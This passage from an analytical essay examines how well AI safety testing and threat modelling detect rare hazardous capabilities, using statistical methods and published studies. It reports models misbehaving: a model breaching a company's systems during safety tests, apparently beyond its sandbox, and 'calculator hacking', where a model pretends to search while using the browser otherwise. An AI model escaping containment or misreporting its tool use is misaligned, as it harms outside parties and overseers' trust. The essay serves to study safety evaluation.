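An autonomous break-in requires at least the ability to get into someone else's computers and the ability to act without human direction. Fifteen months earlier, in the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that a model that combined strong cyber abilities with "Long-range Autonomy" might get past measures such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. It added that such a model could undermine the company's ability to track all its other risks.

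This was far more specific than a general warning about hacking, and the breach came close to what it described. But the framework linked most of its required safeguards to release or to large-scale use inside the company. It is unclear whether a safety test counted as large-scale use. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests.

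Unlike Mythos Preview, the breach is not clearly a hazard that testing found. OpenAI was running safety tests, but such tests are not supposed to cause a real break-in at an outside company. A successful test of the same combination would have revealed the ability inside an environment that could contain it.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the four cases by what the developer had named and tested before the discovery.

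| Group | Case | Who found the hazard | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category not named in the framework | Locating photographs with o3 | Users, within days of release | How much the new tools added; whether outside testers tried it |
| Category named, combination apparently untested | Espionage campaign | Anthropic, while the attackers were using Claude | Which model they used; how closely earlier tests matched the campaign |
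| Category named, combination apparently untested | Hugging Face breach | Unclear; the breach happened during safety testing | Who noticed it first; which other skills the models used; whether OpenAI had already tested the combination |
| Combination tested and found | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and the AI Security Institute | Which combinations accounted for the improvement |

Two of these placements are open to dispute. OpenAI had warned about photo location in 2023, so the o3 case belongs in the first group only if the relevant list is the framework in force in 2025, and in the second if any earlier warning counts. The Hugging Face breach would move to the third group if anything that happens during a test counts as found by testing.

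Three of the four hazards lie in cybersecurity, which both companies had named. This supports threat modelling less strongly than it seems to, because "cybersecurity" covers so many combinations of abilities that naming it gives testers little idea which to try. OpenAI's warning about autonomy and sandboxing was much more useful because testers could learn from it which abilities to try together. Anthropic's reference to orchestrated intrusions was also specific, although it came without a threshold.

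### Why four cases do not give a rate

We know about these cases because somebody noticed and published them, and the chance of each depends on the kind of hazard. The share of all hazards that developers name in advance may therefore differ from the three-quarters found here.

A break-in leaves records on the victim's computers, and companies employ people to look for them, but a person whose photograph reveals a location may never learn that anyone asked a model about it. Discovery also depends on who can see the model's use. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, so it would not have found the same campaign on a competitor's system. Once a model's files are public, a user can run it where no developer can monitor it.

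Testing affects the record in the opposite direction. If a developer finds a hazardous combination and removes the danger before release, the public may never hear of it, so nobody has a count of the hazards that testing has prevented. Mythos Preview is an exception because its developer and a government institute both published their findings.

Suppose that a share *p* of all hazards falls into named categories, and that each of these is *r* times as likely to become public as a hazard in an unnamed category. The expected share of named categories among the published cases is

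*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If named and unnamed hazards are equally likely to become public, *p* equals the published share, 75%. If named hazards are ten times as likely to become public, perhaps because companies watch for them, *p* is only 23%. If they are a tenth as likely, perhaps because testers quietly deal with most of them, *p* is 97%. We therefore can't tell from these four cases alone whether the list misses most hazards or almost none.

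Reading about more incidents would not solve this problem unless researchers also learned how each incident came to light, because more cases with the same bias would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

These cases still show what is possible, regardless of how common they are. The photo location case shows that a framework limited to the most severe harms can omit an ability that people care about. Mythos Preview shows that testers can detect at least some hazardous combinations before general release.

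### Missing categories and missing tests

A hazard can go untested because nobody thought of it, or because testers had listed it but didn't run the right test, often for lack of budget. Running more tests helps only with hazards that were already listed.

Suppose that 20% of hazards fall outside a developer's list and that its tests detect half of those on the list. The developer finds 40% of all hazards. Perfect tests would raise this to 80%, the maximum possible with the same list. Adding the missing categories, with tests of the original quality, would raise it only to 50%, so perfecting the tests would add more. But if the tests already detect 90% of the hazards on the list, perfecting them adds eight percentage points, while completing the list adds 18.

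Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises OpenAI for covering only specific, named and measurable dangers. This is a real weakness, but lack of imagination does not fully explain the o3 case. OpenAI had imagined the danger and measured it with public collections of photographs. It then left the danger off a list reserved for much greater harms, and did not include it in the image tests it reported for the new model. A few employees could have tested for it cheaply with their own holiday pictures. A developer can therefore leave out a category because it has other priorities, even when it has thought of the danger and can afford to test for it.

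Giving people access without telling them exactly what to look for can reveal categories of hazard that nobody has imagined. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI worked with over a thousand early testers for three months. In a sample of their prompts, 20% were requests for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including questions such as "where is this?" These ordinary questions showed one way the model might expose private information. OpenAI used what it learned to improve its evaluations.

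Before releasing o3, OpenAI also invited outside testers to look for unsafe answers to images. The testers compared responses from several unnamed models and picked the least safe. OpenAI's published scores, based on these choices, indicate that the testers generally considered o3 safer than the older o1, but they don't show which subjects the testers tried. A list of the troubling conversations would be more useful for discovering missing categories than a ranking of the models.

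Open-ended searches can also miss hazards, because the people who join them may not share an attacker's aims or resources. A state-sponsored group, for example, will not help the developer improve its list. These searches are more likely to reveal a use that occurs to thousands of ordinary people than one that requires a custom system and a team of hackers.

A missing test is easier to add once a tester knows which abilities to combine. The o3 system card describes a simulated attack on a small online retailer. OpenAI notes that the individual steps were known methods of attack, and that the model should have had some success with them separately. The model also had to find the weaknesses and put the steps in the right order. No model succeeded without help or when given only a rough plan. When given part of the solution already written, o3 and o4-mini completed the attack fairly reliably.

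Results at these three levels of help are more informative than a simple failure, because they indicate how much an attacker would have to supply. OpenAI gave each model 30 attempts at every level, so even this one scenario required 90 runs per model. Testing more networks, tools and kinds of human assistance would multiply the number of runs.

Some tests leave out part of the combination to make the score easier to interpret. OpenAI reported only results without web browsing for its capture-the-flag challenges, because the challenges were public and a model with a browser could have looked up the answers. That is a sensible way to measure problem-solving, but a real attacker would have web access. A tester with more money could write private challenges and allow browsing.

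Cheaper alternatives to buying unpublished flaws can be dangerous. Axios reports that EquiStamp faced prices of up to $100,000 per flaw, and that one leading AI company told EquiStamp its model could simply use the open internet to find new ones. This would avoid the cost of buying flaws but carry the risk of testing on other people's systems.

The Hugging Face breach shows why a larger testing budget must also pay for containment. Running the same tests more often in the same environment would have given the models more opportunities to attack. Axios quotes Chan, the former METR researcher, as agreeing that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help. But he doubts that anyone can securely contain a system much smarter than its builders.

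## Estimating how common hazards are from a random sample

A tester can avoid the bias in the four published cases by drawing combinations at random, so that each one on the list has the same chance of selection. The share of hazardous combinations in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of their share on the whole list.

### Why the size of the space hardly matters

If a share *p* of combinations is hazardous and the tester draws *n* of them, the estimate will typically be off by about

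√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This formula does not include the number of combinations on the list, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the list. For a list of *M* combinations, the exact error is the formula's result multiplied by √((*M* − *n*) / (*M* − 1)). For 10,000 draws from the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 skills, this factor is 0.99. For 10,000 draws from the 8.25 trillion sets of five, it is practically 1. Although there are about 16.5 million times as many sets of five as pairs, a tester needs practically the same number of tests to estimate either hazard rate equally precisely.

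In *Skill-Mix*, the source of some of the combinatorial argument's largest counts, Yu and colleagues estimated performance from a few hundred random draws or fewer. They used 100 draws at five skills, so GPT-4's 36% success rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 400 draws, the margin would be about five.

The calculation does not depend on a theory of how skills combine, because a random draw makes the sample representative even if successes and failures follow no discernible pattern. The combinatorial argument's fourth premise, that one result is no evidence about any other, therefore matters less than it seems to. Even if a single result reveals almost nothing about another particular combination, thousands of randomly drawn results put an upper limit on the likely share of hazardous combinations.

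A margin of five percentage points is good enough for estimating a success rate of 36%, but useless for a hazard that occurs in one combination in a million, because a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly contain no hazards.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose that every test reveals a hazard if there is one. A single random test then comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, the tester looks for the prevalence at which a completely clean run would have only a 5% chance:

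(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* randomly chosen tests find no hazards, the 95% upper bound on the prevalence of hazards is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to sets of five skills chosen from 1,000, at $300 a test.

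| Clean tests | Upper bound on prevalence | Hazardous combinations still possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 250 billion | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 2.5 billion | $3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | about 25 million | $300 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | about 25,000 | $300 billion |

If a developer runs 10,000 tests without finding a hazard, at least 99.97% of combinations are probably safe, but as many as 2.5 billion could still be hazardous. The 2.5 billion is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true number might be zero. But the developer cannot tell from a clean sample whether there are no hazards or a few million.

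Now suppose that one combination in a billion is hazardous. The list then contains about 8,250 hazards. A sample of 10,000 has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of including any of them, so the developer would almost certainly find none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer would need to run about 3 billion tests, which would cost $900 billion. Finding one hazard would still not show the developer where the others are.

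These figures are also too optimistic, because weak elicitation or a refusal can hide a hazard in a combination that the tester did draw. If each test has only a half chance of revealing a hazard that is present, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and up to about 5 billion hazardous combinations could still exist after 10,000 clean tests.

### The chance of a new kind of hazard

When tests do find hazards, the tester can ask how likely the next one is to show a kind that has not appeared before. The Good–Turing estimate answers this from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If *f*₁ is that number, the probability that the next test shows a new kind is about

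*f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose 5,000 random tests reveal various types of hazard, 12 of which appear exactly once. The chance that test 5,001 will show a new type is about 12/5,000, or 0.24%. To see why, imagine picking one of the 5,000 tests at random and pretending it came last. It would have shown something new only if its hazard type appeared in none of the other 4,999 tests, which is true of 12 of the 5,000.

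Another 1,000 tests should therefore reveal about two new types, but the estimate does not give the number of types still missing. The figure would be the same for one unseen type that turns up in 0.24% of tests as for 2,400 types that each turn up once in a million. A developer might find the single type quickly but never find most of the 2,400 rarer ones.

According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the method with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists later used such methods to estimate how many species they had yet to discover. *STADS* applies the method to software testing by counting each kind of program behaviour as a species. A fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to the software under test, takes the place of the ecologist. The tester can then judge how close a long testing run is to completion without first estimating how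 many behaviours exist.

The method is useful even before the tester has found any error. Suppose that a fuzzer has run 5,000 inputs without a crash and has seen 12 harmless behaviours exactly once each. A crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it causes any new behaviour, which is about 12/5,000, or 0.24%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using this estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk when no error has been found, and describes how to extrapolate it to a longer run.

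The estimate has only a weak guarantee of accuracy. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n*. For 5,000 tests, that allows a typical error of up to 1.4 percentage points, several times the estimate. The error is usually much smaller in practice, though a count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance.

Applying the formula to AI models again raises the problem of how finely to divide hazards into types. If a tester treats every hazardous combination as its own type, almost every hazard in the sample will appear once, and the estimate will be close to the total hazard rate. If the tester sorts all hazards into "cyber" and "biological", both types will soon appear twice and the estimate will fall to zero, even if many hazards within each type remain undiscovered. The tests must also be random draws from one fixed distribution, so the formula no longer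 applies if a tester finds something interesting and spends the next hundred tests on variations of it.

### Forecasting failures from the worst queries

A yes-or-no result discards information. A model may refuse two requests in a test, although it would comply with one of them once in a hundred attempts and with the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to predict failures that a test was too small to show. Their method has four steps:

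1. Measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten highest values in the test and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, for instance, the riskiest one should lie at about the top 0.001%.

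The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they come from. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which has a straight tail on this kind of plot.

If the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁵ and the highest is 10⁻³, then the size of the exponent falls from 5 to 3 between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%, which is a factor of 0.6. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again for every further tenfold increase in queries, giving 1.8 for 10,000 queries and 1.08 for 100,000. The developer should therefore expect the riskiest query to have a 1.6% chance of causing the failure in a deployment of 10,000 queries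 and an 8.3% chance in one of 100,000, compared with 0.1% in the test.

The example also shows that the forecast depends heavily on a few values. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 10,000, the factor would have been 0.8 and the forecast for 100,000 queries only about 0.3%. The real method fits all ten points, which makes the line more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

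From the fitted tail they forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the deployment. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when each query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

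### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each, designed to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. The researchers removed any query that already contained the key word, then repeatedly split the rest into small test sets and much larger "deployment" sets to compare each forecast with the actual outcome. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying both.

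Of the misuse forecasts that used a test of 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had a larger average error.

An underestimate gives a developer false confidence, so the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Testers would rather have forecasts that err on the high side, but forecasts that are too low a third of the time still need a safety margin.

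It is hard to know how large that margin should be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses were between two tiny probabilities, because the average absolute difference was below two percentage points. But a developer who relied on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the bad ones.

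The researchers mostly measured the probability of a model producing one fixed sentence. This can be calculated quickly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but it misses other ways of expressing the same harmful fact. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 10,000, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. A developer would most want to catch cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did. The method gave a warning in 75% of these cases.

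These are mainly forecasts of how often a model will give an answer that its developer trained it to withhold, which is closer to propensity than to capability. The same arithmetic would work for a difficult task that a model completes once in a thousand attempts, provided the tester sees enough successes to fit a line. In the Haiku experiment, the researchers had to increase the number of samples from 100 to 500 per query when fewer than ten queries on a subject had produced any harmful answers. If a model fails every attempt at every sampled combination, the tester has no successes to extrapolate from and must go back to the rule of three.

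The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, which are too large to check in practice. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments could not show what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Making rare events easier to sample

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with far fewer answers. They sample from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct the estimate for its higher rate of misbehavior.

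To build the unsafe version, they add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They sample *k* answers from this version and have another model judge which are harmful. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much more or less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model).

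Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then (100/500) × (1/2,000), or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would have been only about 5%.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For the brute-force sampling, they put 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

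Another model also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning roughly the same. The rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If a tester tries a combination of skills in a single prompt, the result may therefore depend more on the wording than on the combination.

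The researchers then used their risk estimates to forecast the worst case on other queries. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than τ, the probability that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were close, but this test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. Angell and colleagues forecast about 5,400 queries from about 2,300, little more than a doubling. They also split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split.

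Importance sampling will usually miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model can give but the unsafe model hardly ever produces. The estimate will still look precise, and drawing more samples may not reveal the omission. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most outside testers do not have.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, works in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar prompts whose results are at least as severe, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top 10%, and 40% of the prompts reach the target after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. They tested it on ten open models and two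 commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

The chosen behaviours were excessively long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition. A computer can score these on a continuous scale, which the method needs to rank prompts by how close they come to the target. Partial progress on a cyberattack might be scored this way too, but a combination of skills that either works or doesn't may give no intermediate scores to guide the search.

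Two other recent works build more directly on the forecasting method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding its more precise estimates of individual probabilities into the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecast to AI agents, and changes how they are trained instead of how hazards are measured. The training uses a small group of tasks to forecast the worst case in a large group. The aim is to produce an agent whose worst behaviour a tester can predict from a few new tasks.

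### Which distribution to sample

A random sample shows how common a hazard is only in the distribution it comes from. If a tester draws evenly from all sets of five skills, a set that includes chess and metaphor counts as much as one that includes finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the vocabulary of a separate language model. This gives them an exact distribution, but one that hardly resembles human requests, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often anything will happen in use.

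OpenAI samples from real use instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations users had with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Other models graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

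OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system, which better engineering could reduce. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation, although the simulation did better on most behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

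The study also shows that a practical detection limit can be several times higher than the rule of three suggests. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a single kind that never appeared in the sample would have a prevalence below 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, a kind must be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which raises the limit to 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

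A random sample of conversations is likely to miss any hazard that occurs much less often than once in that many conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

Past conversations are also a poor guide to requests that nobody has made yet. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so they will bring a more capable model tasks that are missing from the old traffic. The OpenAI sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and direct connections from other software, which an attacker might well use to build an automated system. Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's traffic. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023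 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still close enough to be useful.

### Sampling more where hazards seem likely

Stratified sampling lets a tester concentrate on suspicious combinations while still estimating how common hazards are across the whole list. The tester divides the list into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the group's true share of the list. Williams and colleagues suggest using this method to find rarer failures.

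Suppose that experts consider 1% of the five-way combinations suspicious, about 82.5 billion of them. A plain random sample of 10,000 combinations would include about 100 suspicious ones. A stratified sample might instead use 5,000 tests on the suspicious combinations and 5,000 on the other 99%. If 50 of the suspicious tests reveal a hazard and none of the others do, the estimated prevalence is 1% of the suspicious 1%, or 0.01% of all combinations. Without weighting the two groups by size, the tester would report 0.5%, which is 50 times too high.

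If all 10,000 tests are clean, the upper bound on the hazard rate among the suspicious combinations falls from 3% to 0.06%, which reduces the number of possible hazards from about 2.5 billion to about 50 million. Among the others, which now get half as many tests, the bound doubles, to nearly 5 billion hazards. Stratification is therefore worthwhile only if the experts have reason to think the unsuspicious 99% is nearly free of hazards. Threat modelling depends on the same claim, and a clean sample of 5,000 is much too small to confirm it.

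### From a small rate to a daily event

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model, because of the volume of queries. In a minimal example from Angell and colleagues, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, so it produces one harmful answer a day on average. At a billion queries a day, it would produce 1,000.

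A clean test is much less reassuring at this scale. If the 10,000 clean tests had used queries like those of real users, the upper bound of 0.03% would still allow 300,000 harmful answers in every billion. OpenAI's lower limit of 0.00286% would allow nearly 29,000. Finding a one-in-a-billion hazard takes about 3 billion random trials, which is more than the developer could afford to run, but users of a service with a billion queries a day run that many in three days.

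The amount of harm depends on who receives the answers. Many will go to people who were curious or careless and do nothing with them. If only one recipient in a million would act on a harmful answer, 1,000 such answers a day would lead to about one attempt every three years. But people who intend harm will ask more often and reword their requests when the model refuses, so the average rate across all users understates how often they will get harmful answers.

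Release at least gives the developer a much larger sample, drawn from the right distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities while a model is in use. If the highest probabilities start to rise, the developer can forecast how long the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely, and act before one occurs.

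## What a finite set of tests cannot certify

A developer who tracks failure rates after release is still estimating averages. A single exception barely changes an average, but it disproves the claim that no combination on a list is hazardous. For example, if a model answers a million questions and gets one wrong, the claim that it is always right is false, even though it is right more than 99.99% of the time.

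Wu and colleagues prove that a tester can estimate a huge number of averages from a fairly small sample if the tasks behind those averages overlap enough. They also prove that to show there are no exceptions, a tester needs either an enormous number of tests or some knowledge of how the model's answers depend on one another.

### Many averages from one sample

The positive result concerns environments, which are sources of test questions. For the combinatorial argument, each set of five skills can count as an environment, made up of the tasks that require those five. The tester wants to estimate the model's average score in every environment at once.

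If no two environments share a question, the tester has to test each one separately. Wu and colleagues show this with a model that behaves like a collection of slightly biased coins, one for each environment. Tossing one coin gives no information about the others, so the tester has to toss every coin enough times to learn which way it leans. Finding only the highest average is no easier, since any coin could have it.

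If the environments overlap, one answer can count towards several averages. The tester draws every question from a shared pool and reweights the answers for each environment. Suppose half the questions in the pool are in English and half in French. To estimate the average for people who ask only in English, the tester counts each English answer twice and each French answer as zero. This takes about twice as many tests as drawing only English questions, but the tester can use the same sample to estimate the average for people who ask in French.

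In general, the number of tests that is enough grows in proportion to

(1 + *V*) · log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

where

- *m* is the number of environments;
- *ε* is the largest error the tester will accept in any of the *m* averages;
- *δ* is the chance the tester will accept that at least one average is off by more than *ε*;
- *V* measures how badly the pool fits the environment it fits worst, once the tester has chosen the best possible pool.

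The misfit for one environment is calculated from the ratio of each question's probability in the environment to its probability in the pool. Subtracting 1 from each ratio, squaring the result, and averaging the squares over the pool gives the misfit. In the language example, the ratio is 2 for English questions and 0 for French ones, so every square is 1 and *V* is 1. If each environment were spread evenly over a hundredth of the pool, 1 + *V* would be at most 100.

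The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. The natural logarithm of 8.25 trillion is about 30, and including *δ* at 5% brings the total to about 33, compared with 3 for a single environment. With 8.25 trillion averages, there are far more chances for one of them to be wrong, so each estimate has to be much more reliable. But the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so a sample 11 times as large is enough.

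If *V* were 1 and the tester accepted errors of five percentage points, the formula would give about 26,000 tests, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Even with a constant of 30, the total for all the sets of five would be fewer than 800,000 tests. Running 400 tests on each set separately would take 3.3 quadrillion tests.

The result extends to some infinite families. If each environment produces strings of *k* tosses of a coin with its own bias, the number of tests grows only slightly faster than √*k*, although there are infinitely many possible biases.

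### Why the logarithm helps so little

Combinations of skills overlap much less than this. Suppose each task in the pool requires 20 skills, chosen at random from 1,000. Only about one task in 532 million includes a particular set of five, so 1 + *V* is about 532 million. With the same error margin as before, the formula gives about 7 trillion tests before multiplying by the constant, nearly as many as the 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. If each task required only five skills, no two environments would share a task, and 1 + *V* would be 8.25 trillion.

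Wu and colleagues prove that a tester who draws from a fixed pool cannot avoid the factor *V*, even with a better way of reweighting the answers, as long as no environment relies too heavily on questions that are extremely rare in the pool.

A margin of five percentage points is also far too wide for most hazards. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, *ε* has to be smaller than 0.001, so 1/*ε*² is more than a million. Even with *V* at 1, the formula gives at least 65 million tests. The formula overstates the number of tests needed to rule out a rare event, because a run of clean tests gives a tighter bound, as in the rule of three. But to rule out a rate of one in a million for every combination at once, a tester would still need about 65 million clean tests, and that number would again be enough only if the combinations overlapped as much as the two languages do.

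Testers can certify that a success rate is below a stated threshold, and the number of trials they need depends on that threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat negative findings this way. Their procedure lets a tester stop early when the evidence is clear, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average if the capability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. More trials would fix that problem, but would still show only that the rate is low.

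### A hidden block of failures

Wu and colleagues' negative result is about claims that allow few exceptions or none. The inputs are all the strings of *n* zeros and ones, of which there are 2ⁿ. The model is a small logic circuit that either handles an input correctly or fails on it. (For a hazardous capability, a "failure" would be a harmful success.) The tester tries *T* inputs and then has to state how many of the 2ⁿ inputs the model fails on, to within *M*. According to the theorem, no method gives a correct answer at least two-thirds of the time for every such circuit if

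*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

The proof sets up a game that the tester cannot win often enough:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, the tester gets a model with no failures. On tails, the tester gets one that fails on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random, and nowhere else.
2. Consider the inputs that the tester would try if every answer came back correct. There are at most *T* of them, so the chance that the block contains any is about *T*(2*M* + 1)/2ⁿ at most. The condition keeps this to a quarter.
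3. At least three-quarters of the time, then, a tester with the faulty model sees exactly what a tester with the perfect model would see, and has to give the same estimate.
4. No number is within *M* of both 0 and 2*M* + 1, so that estimate is wrong for at least one of the two models.
5. Each model is equally likely, so the tester is wrong at least three-eighths of the time, which is more than the one-third allowed.

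Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is the same until an input lands in the block. Choosing inputs at random does not help either.

For *n* = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the tester can run a million queries, the condition allows *M* to be about 137,000, so the block can contain nearly 275,000 failing inputs. A tester who has seen a million correct answers could not reliably tell this model from a perfect one. The theorem holds for sufficiently large *n*, and Wu and colleagues do not specify how large, so these figures only illustrate the size of the bound.

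If a million random tests all passed, there could still be up to about 3.3 million failing inputs by the rule of three. Choosing the inputs more carefully might reduce that figure, but no choice could guarantee an error below about 137,000.

Ruling out even one exception takes the most tests. *M* is then zero, and the tester has to try more than a quarter of all the inputs. For 8.25 trillion sets of five skills, the same calculation gives about 2 trillion tests, which would cost about $600 trillion at $300 each. That is still about a quarter of the cost of exhaustive testing, even though it allows the tester to be wrong a third of the time.

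The faulty model can be simple. Its circuit only has to compare each input with the two ends of the block, which for *n* = 40 means storing two 40-digit binary numbers. A tester can make far more queries than there are digits in the model's complete description and still miss the failures. Someone who could read the circuit would find the two numbers at once, but the theorem is about testers who see only the answers.

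### Whether trained models are like arbitrary circuits

The theorem covers every function that a circuit of the given size can compute, including many that no training process would produce. An unrestricted model could give any answer to an untested input. A trained model may be much more regular, because whatever lets it solve one problem may also let it solve similar ones. Wu and colleagues expect comparable impossibility results for neural networks but have not proved any. Such a result would also cover every network of a given size, not just the ones developers train.

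Parity functions are an example of helpful structure. A parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in a chosen set of positions in a binary string is odd, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model is a parity function and an output of 1 counts as a failure. If the set of positions is empty, the model never fails. Otherwise, it fails on exactly half of the inputs, because flipping the digit in any one chosen position always changes the output, which pairs each failing input with one that passes.

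Each random test has an even chance of exposing a faulty parity function, so 20 tests would all miss it only about once in a million times. This is true even though there are 1.1 trillion parity functions for strings of 40 digits. The tester can predict every answer after 40 tests by submitting each string that contains a single 1, because the answers show which positions the function uses.

A parity function has the same 1.1 trillion possible inputs as the arbitrary circuit that a million tests could not certify, but it cannot have an isolated exception. The combinatorial argument's fourth premise, that one result is no evidence about any other, is therefore close to true of arbitrary circuits but false of parity functions. Language models must lie somewhere between the two, and only measuring how their results on different tasks are related can show where.

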